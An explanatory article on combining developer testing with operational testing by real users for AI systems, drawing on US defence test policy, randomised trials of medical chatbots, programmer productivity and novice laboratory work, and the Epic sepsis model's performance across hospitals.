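# Integrating developer testing with operational testing by real users for AI systems

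## What developer testing and operational testing each measure

In developer testing, the makers of a system, or people working for them, look for faults and compare the system with its specifications. In operational testing, typical users do real or realistic work with the version that is about to go into service, in the conditions where they will use it. This distinction has long been used in buying aircraft and weapons, and it also applies to any AI system whose value depends on what somebody does with its output. "System" here means the AI model together with its interface, data feeds, instructions and safeguards.

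### The definitions

US rules for military equipment distinguish operational testing from developer testing. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Instruction 5000.98, 2024) describes operational testing as testing a system in the form the forces will field, under realistic combat conditions and with typical military users, and evaluating the results. The manufacturer's staff may take part only to the extent that they will help run or maintain the system in service.

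An operational test yields two main judgements, operational effectiveness and operational suitability. Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit, including its people, can carry out its missions when equipped with the system. Under an older definition, in the Department of the Air Force's *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2021), effectiveness was what the system itself could accomplish when representative personnel used it. Suitability concerns whether the forces can keep the system working in the field, which involves reliability, training, staffing and the interface between person and machine.

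Instruction 5000.98 uses the term "developmental test and evaluation", the defence name for developer testing, but does not define it. The Department of the Air Force defines it by its purposes, which are to try out design approaches, measure technical performance against the contract, find deficiencies early enough to fix them, and predict how the whole system will perform in its intended environment. A developer test may well include a forecast of performance in the field, which the operational test then checks.

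According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, contractors and the government conduct developmental testing together, while the government alone conducts operational testing. This wording may change, since GAO says that as of March 2026 the Pentagon planned to revise its test policies by the end of the year.

### The traditional sequence

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of practice in the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the order in which aircraft have gone through the two kinds of testing. Developer testing comes first and checks whether the system meets technical specifications and contract terms. If it fails, engineers correct the design before testing continues. Once it passes, it moves to operational testing, where representative personnel try to accomplish a mission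 with it. It is cleared for fielding if it passes and otherwise returns to developer testing. After fielding, an ordinary unit shows that it can use the system. Further development and testing may continue for several years, and they end when the system can perform all its intended missions.

The National Academies committee concluded that this arrangement, which had served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years, fails for AI. The committee argued that a deployed model is certain to meet conditions absent from its training data and will sometimes behave in ways nobody anticipated. The developers then have to retrain it on the new cases. The retrained model is not the one that passed the operational test, so somebody has to check it against both the old conditions and the new ones.

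This is a much stronger argument against treating a pass as permanent than against having an operational test, and current policy keeps one. Instruction 5000.98 also provides for follow-on operational tests after fielding, and calls for a "more dynamic" version of them for systems that will keep changing, with AI as one of its examples.

### Four things to measure in one hospital

"Does it work?" can refer to at least four different things. Take a triage assistant, software that reads the symptoms, vital signs and history of a patient arriving at an emergency department and suggests to the nurse how soon a doctor should see that patient. Suppose that 1,000 people arrive and 100 of them need a doctor within the hour. (The figures here are invented, to show how the measurements come apart.)

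The developers run the model on these patients' stored records, and it marks 90 of the 100 as urgent. This result measures how the model performs with complete records, and it depends on how well the stored records resemble future patients. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that a model trained on unrepresentative data will probably be ineffective, but may appear effective if the test data are also unrealistic.

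The next thing to measure is the system's behaviour. In the live department, the software receives the vital signs of 15 of those 90 patients only after the nurse has placed those patients in the queue, so only 75 alerts arrive in time, even though nothing is wrong with the model. The guidebook explains that parts that work well separately can behave unexpectedly once engineers join them, so it recommends joining them in small steps and testing at each step.

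Testing can also measure the decisions of the human-AI team, meaning the nurses and the system together. The nurses act on 60 of the 75 timely alerts and pass over the other 15. Of the 25 urgent patients without a timely alert, they spot 18 unaided. The team therefore sends 78 of the 100 through quickly, which is better than the system's 75 and worse than the model's 90. Neither of those numbers is enough to predict the team's result, which depends heavily on what the Department of Defense guidebook calls calibrated trust, where the user's reliance on a system matches how well the system performs.

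The last measure is the patient's outcome. If the same nurses would have picked out 72 of the 100 without the assistant, it has helped them find six more. Whether those six recover better depends on whether a doctor is free to see them, and each false alarm that moves a patient up the queue makes someone else wait. The same product can score 90% on stored records and help nurses find six more patients in a hundred.

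The guidebook divides testing in nearly the same way, into model, systems integration, human-systems integration and operational testing, with the success of a mission where a hospital would put the health of a patient. It adds that the areas overlap. Both kinds of testing have something to ask at every level:

| Level | Question for developer testing | Question for operational testing |
|---|---|---|
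| The model's answers | How often does the model rank stored cases correctly, and on which kinds of case does it fail? | Does that accuracy hold for the patients who come to this hospital? |
| The system's behaviour | Do the data feeds, interface and safeguards work together as specified? | Do alerts arrive in time on a crowded night, with half-finished records? |
| The human-AI team's decisions | Can nurses in a practice session follow the advice, and reject it when it is wrong? | Whom do ordinary nurses, with their usual training and workload, send through first? |
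| The patient's outcome | What benefit should follow if staff act on good advice? | Do patients do better than they would have done without the assistant? |

The guidebook makes a similar split for particular human factors. It assigns developer testers to examine usability one subsystem at a time and operational testers to examine the usability of the whole system. Both should check whether the information helps people finish their tasks, but operational testers should also check whether people can still understand it during a realistic spike in workload. The guidebook calls for judging the quality of training on representative users, not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, which are hand-picked teams who would make almost any system look good.

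Developer testing can only forecast the patient's outcome, while operational testing is poor at identifying the cause of a failure. If waiting times for urgent patients do not fall, testers cannot tell from the waiting times alone whether the model was wrong, the alert was late, the nurse ignored it or no doctor was available. They need records from the lower levels to find out. Operational tests also tend to be small, so a fault that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear among 1,000 arrivals, whereas a developer with enough stored records can search for it.

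In medicine, developers first test a model on stored records with known correct diagnoses, and researchers later give the system to clinicians and follow what happens to their patients. Tests on stored records provide a good deal of information about the model's answers but very little about the clinicians who would use them.

AI companies usually begin with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and with attack testing, in which experts try to make the system misbehave. They then get most of their evidence about ordinary users after releasing the system to the public, whereas the military sequence produces that evidence before the decision to field a system.

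### Integrated testing

Integrated testing means planning test events so that the same data can be used to answer both developer and operational questions. *Integrated Testing*, a guidance note from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reproduces a definition that the Pentagon's operational test and acquisition offices agreed on in 2008. Under that definition, the parties plan and run test events together and share the data, and each then analyzes the data independently. Instruction 5000.98 has a narrower version, in which contractor and developer tests still serve their original purpose but also generate data for the operational evaluation.

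In the hospital, an integrated test might be a simulated shift in which the department's own nurses use the near-final assistant. The developers would study the recordings for crashes, delays and wrong rankings, while the hospital's evaluators would study the nurses' decisions.

According to DOT&E, data from a developer test can serve an operational evaluation if the equipment represents the production version and the measure is equally valid under both sets of conditions. A ship's cargo capacity is an easy case because the space is the same whoever measures it. The Navy's Self-Defense Test Ship, a former destroyer at which testers fly aerial targets, is a harder case. A firing can count as both developer and operational testing if the targets match real anti-ship missiles and follow the same flight paths. But civilian experts operate the ship's combat system by remote control, so the result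 shows far more about the equipment than about how a ship's crew would use it. A comparable test of the triage assistant would provide evidence about the system's behaviour but not about the team. The guidance calls for a dedicated operational test of anything that depends on the mission, the scenario or the interaction of the whole chain.

By definition, developer and operational testers in integrated testing share data but evaluate it separately, though people sometimes take the term to mean merging their organisations. Under the Department of the Air Force's procedure, the two groups decide together which data a single test event can supply, but each writes its own framework for evaluating the data. Integrated testing also does not replace the dedicated initial operational test that US law requires before full-rate production of major weapons.

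Monitoring after release also differs from integrated testing. It records how a version already in service performs on whatever cases arrive, while an integrated test puts chosen questions to a system to inform a decision. The two should be used together, and the Department of Defense guidebook calls for continuous monitoring with thresholds that trigger intervention when performance drops. Terminology varies, though. The National Academies use "real-time operational testing" for the continuous maintenance and testing of AI systems in use, which includes some of what others would call monitoring.

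### Randomised trials and 95% intervals

Calculating the gain of six patients in the triage example required knowing what the nurses would have done without the assistant, which nobody can observe for the same patients on the same night. Comparing this year with last year is risky because the patients, staffing or season may also have changed.

A randomised trial deals with this by having a computer randomly assign each arriving patient to care with or without the assistant. With enough patients, the two groups will be much alike in age, severity of illness and characteristics nobody recorded, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce is evidence that the assistant had an effect. However, nurses who learn from the assistant may apply what they learned to patients in the other group, so researchers sometimes randomise whole wards or hospitals, which takes more patients to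 reach the same precision.

Even a well-run trial gives an answer blurred by chance, and a 95% interval expresses how blurred. Suppose each group contains 1,000 urgent patients, and nurses send 78% of them through quickly with the assistant and 72% without it. The difference is six percentage points. A standard approximation for the interval is

0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000),

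which runs from about 2 to about 10 points. With only 100 urgent patients in each group, the same percentages give an interval from about 6 points worse to 18 points better, and the trial could not rule out that the assistant does harm. The "95%" describes the method: if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference.

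The calculation accounts only for chance. If the developers' engineers had stood in for the nurses, adding more patients would narrow the interval around the engineers' result but would not show how the hospital's nurses would perform.

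## How users change what an AI system achieves

The same model can produce quite different results depending on who uses it. Engineers who stood in for nurses in a trial, for example, would distort it because they would type different things into the software, read its output differently and trust it at different times. Randomised trials published in 2025 and 2026 have measured how users affect results, with members of the public, experienced programmers and laboratory novices.

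### From question to result

Working with an AI system takes four steps: the user describes the problem, the model answers, the user interprets the answer, and the user accepts or rejects it. Most benchmarks test only the model's answer. Each test question already contains a full description of the problem, and a scoring rule replaces the user who would have to read the answer and act on it.

An example with invented figures shows how much the other steps can matter. A chatbot gives the right advice on 95% of test cases, all of which contain every relevant fact. Then 1,000 members of the public ask it about the same kinds of problems. 700 of them mention the facts it needs, and it advises 665 of those correctly. The other 300 leave out something important, and it advises only 150 of them correctly. In total, 815 people get the right advice and 185 get the wrong advice.

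What people do next depends on whether they understand the advice and whether they believe it. These are hard to tell apart from outside, so the example combines them. People adopt right advice 70% of the time and reject wrong advice 40% of the time. Anyone who rejects the advice decides alone, and people deciding alone are right 30% of the time. Of the 815 with right advice, about 571 adopt it, and about 73 reject it but reach the right decision anyway. Of the 185 with wrong advice, 74 reject it, and about 22 of those then get it right. The total is 666, or about 67%. Writing r for the share of people who receive right advice:

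r = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.815

success = r × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30) + (1 − r) × 0.40 × 0.30 ≈ 0.67

The chatbot is still very useful here, since the same people would have been right only 30% of the time without it. But a health service that planned on 95% would be in for a surprise. Changing one figure at a time shows where the losses come from:

| Change to the example | Share of people who end up right |
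|---|---|
| No change | 67% |
| The model is always right when it has the facts | 69% |
| Users reject wrong advice 80% of the time | 69% |
| Users give the needed facts 90% of the time | 73% |
| The model asks for every missing fact and gets it | 76% |
| Users adopt right advice 90% of the time | 78% |
| The model is always right, with or without the facts | 79% |

Raising the test score from 95% to 100% raises the result by about two percentage points, while getting users to adopt correct advice more often raises it by 11. Even if the model never made a mistake, the result would be 79%, because users would still reject 30% of its advice.

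The calculation assumes the steps are independent, but they probably are not. A case confusing enough to mislead the model may well mislead the user too, so people who reject wrong advice might be right less than 30% of the time. People who leave out facts may also be worse at judging the answer. Testers therefore have to follow the same people through all four steps, rather than measure each step in a separate study with different people and multiply the results.

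### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Users over-rely on an AI system when they follow its wrong advice and under-rely on it when they discard its correct advice. Calibrated trust, a goal in the Department of Defense guidebook, would avoid both.

In the example, people who adopted all the right advice and rejected all the wrong advice would succeed 87% of the time. The actual success rate is 20 points lower. Under-reliance accounts for 17 of those points. Over-reliance accounts for only 3, because people who are right 30% of the time on their own lose little by following bad advice.

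The balance between over-reliance and under-reliance changes with the user's skill. Professionals who are right 75% of the time alone, but have the same habits of accepting and rejecting answers, would be right 81% of the time with the same chatbot. This is slightly worse than if they accepted every answer. Over-reliance now lowers their accuracy by about 8 points and under-reliance by about 6. An on-screen notice telling people to be wary of the chatbot might therefore make professionals more accurate but the public less accurate, and testers would have to try it on both groups to find this out.

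*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) gave 50 US physicians written cases to diagnose and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4 along with their usual references. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A natural explanation is that the physicians with GPT-4 relied on it too little, but differences in how the problems were described may also have contributed, because the researchers wrote the prompts when GPT-4 worked alone. The trial is now mostly of historical interest because OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times, and clinicians with AI have done better than those without it in some later trials.

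### A trial of medical advice with the public

A team at the University of Oxford tested something close to the worked example. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 online participants, selected to represent the demographics of UK adults. Each participant read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and had to say what the condition might be and where the person should go for help. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

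The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which carries the journal's news release, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and picked a suitable next step 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively, which was no better than the control group.

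The drop is about 60 points for naming conditions but only about 12 for choosing what to do, partly because the models were not very good at choosing what to do even without users. For somebody at home with a bad headache, whether to go to hospital tonight matters more than the name of the illness. A developer who tested only diagnosis would have missed both this weakness in the models and the difficulty people had using them.

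Conversations failed at several of the four steps. Participants often did not know which facts the model needed. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a participant who told the model about severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the missing details would have pointed to gallstones.

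Wording also affected GPT-4o's advice. Two participants had the same scenario, a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. The other wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o said to go to the emergency room. Neither description was unreasonable, because someone without medical training has no particular reason to know that a doctor would listen for the word "suddenly".

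The models often mixed good and bad suggestions, and Bean and colleagues found that participants struggled to tell them apart. According to The Star, about half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users had typed or left out. The researchers examined 30 conversations by hand, which is enough to identify kinds of failure but too few to measure accurately how common each one is.

The participants were also acting out someone else's illness. Ethan Goh, who led the 2024 trial with physicians, pointed out that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. This could shift the result in either direction. A real patient can say where it hurts without rereading a page of text, but may also be frightened or embarrassed. The role-play trial is therefore strong evidence that the models' scores did not carry over to these users, but weaker evidence about how often a sick person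 at home would be misled.

### Simulated users

Trials with 1,300 people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. They give this simulated user a description of a person and a goal, and it converses with the system under test. Developers can run thousands of these conversations overnight and repeat them exactly after each change to the system.

In the Oxford trial, neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations predicted the difficulties people had. A later study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), looks more closely at why. It compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent must resolve a customer's request. The simulated users were more uniform and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, objected less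 often when a conversation went wrong, and often rated the agent's work more favorably.

In the worked example, measured success would rise from 67% to 74%, with no change to the chatbot, if a simulated user supplied the needed facts 95% of the time and otherwise behaved like a person. A developer might mistake the 74% for the true success rate.

Simulated users can also understate a system's performance. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. So a developer cannot correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the correction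 depends on the task and on who the users will be.

Training on real conversations can improve simulated users. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 questions from a standard multiple-choice benchmark by talking to one of two models, which produced 7,336 conversations. The models' accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of the people using them. They then trained a simulated user on some of the conversations. On questions it had not seen, the correlation between its results and those of real users rose by more than 20 points.

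That seems the most promising use of simulation, but someone has to run the human study first. It is also unclear how long a simulator stays accurate after people's habits or the model itself change. Such work needs material like the Oxford team's 1,800 conversations, which *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) reuses to rate how the models communicate.

Another approach is to make large human studies cheaper to repeat. Schwartz and Waters (*Real-World AI Evaluation*, 2026) propose a shared facility in which large remote panels of people try commercial AI systems on realistic tasks and report how they used, adapted or abandoned the systems. Schwartz and Waters call the variation among users "user entropy" and argue that evaluators should measure it, whereas developer tests usually treat it as noise. The difference between "terrible" and "suddenly" in the Oxford trial was this kind of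 variation, and averaging over it would have hidden a dangerous answer.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Programming is a harder case for the idea that users limit what AI systems achieve, because experienced programmers know their subject and can check the output. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

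The developers listed 246 real tasks in total and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss for each task then decided whether the developer could use AI on it. Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Fixing each task before the toss was important because some earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase without anybody getting more done.

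The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed) ÷ (average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so that a negative value means AI saved time. The developers expected S to be −24%. Economists predicted −39% and machine-learning experts −38%. The measured value was +19%, which means that a task of 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. The 95% interval ran from +2% to +39%, so a very small slowdown would also fit the data.

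Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, though it had slowed them down. This error may stay relevant longer than the slowdown itself, because it concerns a method of testing and not a particular tool. Asking users whether a system helps them is the easiest form of operational testing, and here their answer was the opposite of the measured result. The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned that many of these were specific to the setting, and that the result did not mean AI was useless to programmers elsewhere.

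The 19% figure no longer describes current tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate of −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new recruits (interval −15% to +9%). Both estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero.

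METR (2026) considers even these numbers unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. By late 2025, many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, so the people who expected the most from it stayed out of the study. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20, and such tasks would have shown a large gain. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this selection worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

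Operational testers elsewhere will probably meet this difficulty too. A trial needs some users to go without the system, but once people depend on it, those who agree to give it up are no longer representative. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by comparing two AI models. Everyone in this pilot worked on the same task, making a model-training program run faster, and researchers randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that a better model can improve the results of people working with AI. The pilot did not show how either group would have done without AI, and a single task of this kind may favour the newer model more than ordinary work would.

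Surveys give higher figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how AI had changed their work, and the median answer was that they completed tasks three times as fast. For the value of their work, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how the question was worded. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive chart of their data. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, reported the smallest gains of any group.

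### Novices in a biology laboratory

The gap between a model's score and a user's success has the opposite implication in safety evaluation. A high score on a written test suggests that the model might help somebody do harm, but the user's difficulties make the danger smaller than the score implies.

By mid-2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models helped people with little laboratory experience do the physical work. They recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The novices attempted five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 had the internet and the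 leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. They were wrong about the effect of AI and about how hard the tasks would be with or without it.

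So few people finished that the main comparison is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their other measures lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect from those models unlikely, but it does not show that they had no effect.

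The records of what participants did help explain the contrast with the written tests. Experts write the questions in those tests using the correct technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask. A novice may also miss a bad answer, and in the molecular cloning task the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, though some of the work depends on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

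The trial's result provides little reassurance about misuse. A test of usefulness should recruit typical users, but someone planning to misuse a model may be far more skilled and persistent than a typical undergraduate, and only has to succeed once. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models have also improved since August 2025, so for a decision about a current model, the trial is more useful as a design to repeat than as reassurance.

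### Whether better models or trained users close the gap

One objection to all these trials is that they tested old models with people who did not know how to use them. If that explains the gap, it should close as models improve and users gain experience, and developers could then safely go back to relying on model scores.

There is a good deal of evidence for part of this. OpenAI told the New York Times that the models behind ChatGPT had become significantly better at health questions since the Oxford trial, and were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. These are the company's own figures, and they describe what the models do, not what happens to users. But the mechanism is plausible. Asking questions directly addresses the problem of users leaving out facts, and makes a difference of up to nine points in the worked example. Bean himself said that chatbots should ask for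 missing information, as doctors do.

A study with real patients also gives some support. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Its suggested diagnoses matched the eventual one in more than half of cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the preset safety rules, though they corrected or added to as many as six. These patients had their own symptoms, which answers the complaint about made-up scenarios. However, the study had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and was funded by Google's parent company. The patients also had a doctor's appointment coming up, so they did not have to rely on the chatbot's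 suggestions to decide what to do. The study shows that a chatbot can take a useful history under supervision, but it does not show whether people at home make better decisions with one.

The evidence that training closes the gap is weaker. Everyone in the biology trial received four hours of instruction in using language models, and those who then used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suspect that longer training would have helped, which is reasonable, but their trial didn't test it. METR's first group of programmers also had some training in Cursor, though only 44% had used it before. Training is also an option only where somebody controls who the users are, as a hospital does when its nurses use a system, and not for a chatbot that anyone can ask about a headache.

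Better models can also move the difficulty to a different step. A coding agent, which can carry out a long task with little supervision, needs less help with describing the problem because it can look up facts in the code, but someone still has to decide whether to accept its work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed about 700 firms until March 2026 and compared changes at firms that adopted AI tools early with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of finished pieces of work rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the data rule out one of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision.

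The firms in this study chose when to adopt the tool, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's, and firms may since have found ways to review code faster. But a test that timed individual programmers would have recorded a large gain, and a firm that bought the tool on that basis would have been disappointed. The representative users of a coding agent therefore include the colleagues who check the code.

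The gap can shrink, as the objection says, but that doesn't mean developers can go back to relying on model scores. A company that looked only at the scores would not know whether its users were getting most of the benefit or whether reviewing had become the bottleneck. It would need to measure the human-AI team again after any large change to the model, because such measurements can go out of date quickly, as the 2025 results for programmers show.

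Users' skills can also change as they use a system. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which benchmark scores did not match usefulness. Because the paper selected cases with a mismatch, the count can't be used to estimate how common mismatches are. The paper more helpfully separates how well people do with a system from how well they do without it after months of use, since people who rely on an assistant may lose the ability to work alone. In the worked example, the professionals who were right 75% of the time on their own reached 81% with the chatbot. If a year of using it lowered their unaided accuracy to 60%, their accuracy with the chatbot would fall to 76%, even though the model and its test score had stayed the same.

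## How the place of use changes performance

A model can perform well in one place and badly in another, even when the users are equally capable. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to build and test the system and the cases that arise in use. Test results predict performance less reliably as this difference grows.

### Sources of distribution shift

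Equipment is the most tangible reason that performance changes with the place of use. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* uses photographs from Thailand's national screening programme for diabetic eye disease, taken with at least seven camera models with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. How staff use a camera also matters. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in the proportion of gradable photographs when field workers use handheld cameras without dilating the patient's pupils.

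Patients also differ between hospitals. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that models for reading mammograms lost accuracy when moved from one institution to another. Patients at Emory University were younger than those at Duke University, and those in a dataset from the company iCAD were older.

Software that reads medical records depends on how staff write them. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* lists coding conventions and documentation habits among the causes of shift. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore give the same model different inputs.

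Conditions also change over time. *Validation is not enough* describes three common ways to validate a clinical model: on held-back records from the same source, on later records from the same health system, and on records from another institution. All three can estimate performance under conditions like those in the records, but hospitals keep changing their software, paperwork and routines after they install a model. The model may cause some of these changes, because staff who receive its alerts may start ordering different tests.

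In war, an adversary may create the shift on purpose, whereas cameras and patients do not change in order to defeat a model. An enemy who learns which conditions confuse the model will try to produce them.

A new setting harms a model's performance only if the model's answers depend on something that has changed, and sometimes performance improves. Developers usually can't predict the effect.

### How common the condition is

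One kind of shift occurs when the share of patients with the condition changes, even if the individual patients do not differ in other ways. Three measures help explain it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition for whom the system raises an alarm. Specificity is the share of people without the condition for whom it raises no alarm. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, which is what a nurse needs to know when an alarm goes off.

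Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. If p is the proportion of people who have it,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

The table applies this to 1,000 people and a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| People with the condition | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
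|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 (2%) | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The system is equally good at its task in every row. But when 2% of people have the condition, staff see more than five false alarms for every correct one, and may reasonably start to ignore all alarms.

Developers often test on collections with a much higher share of positive cases than a clinic sees, because positive cases are scarce and measuring sensitivity requires enough of them. In the breast study, 447 of the 449 iCAD cases were malignant, compared with 36 of 78 in the Duke test set and 27 of 103 at Emory. If a tool had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, its alarms would be correct almost every time on the iCAD cases, 89% of the time at Duke and 76% of the time at Emory.

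This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from place to place, which is often too optimistic. A hospital with fewer cases may also have milder or more unusual ones, so testers need to check both measures in each place too.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

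In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an outside validation of Epic's sepsis prediction tool, based on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals. They measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The AUC is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

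Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model missed 1,709 of these, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. Of the patients it identified, many were already being treated, and only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic's developers had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Billing practices differ between hospitals, and a model built this way can score well by flagging patients whose sepsis doctors have already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and removed scores that came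 after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. The lower figure is therefore better evidence of the model's usefulness, but the whole drop should not be attributed to differences in Michigan's patients.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations, so the model did worse than chance in at least one of them and matched Epic's best figure in another. Medical AI typically loses some performance on outside data, though less than the model lost at Michigan. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that 81% of 86 radiology algorithms did worse on outside data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUC.

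Epic released a second version in 2022 that used a clinical definition of sepsis and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it over 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so its forecast was about right this time, and two of the four systems did better than forecast.

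The differences between hospitals remained, however. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the model's alert threshold at 14 out of 100, while Emory could set it at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients. The model was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth in Cleveland (0.92) than at Oregon Health & Science University (0.85). Yet 20% of its alarms were correct at MetroHealth, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients.

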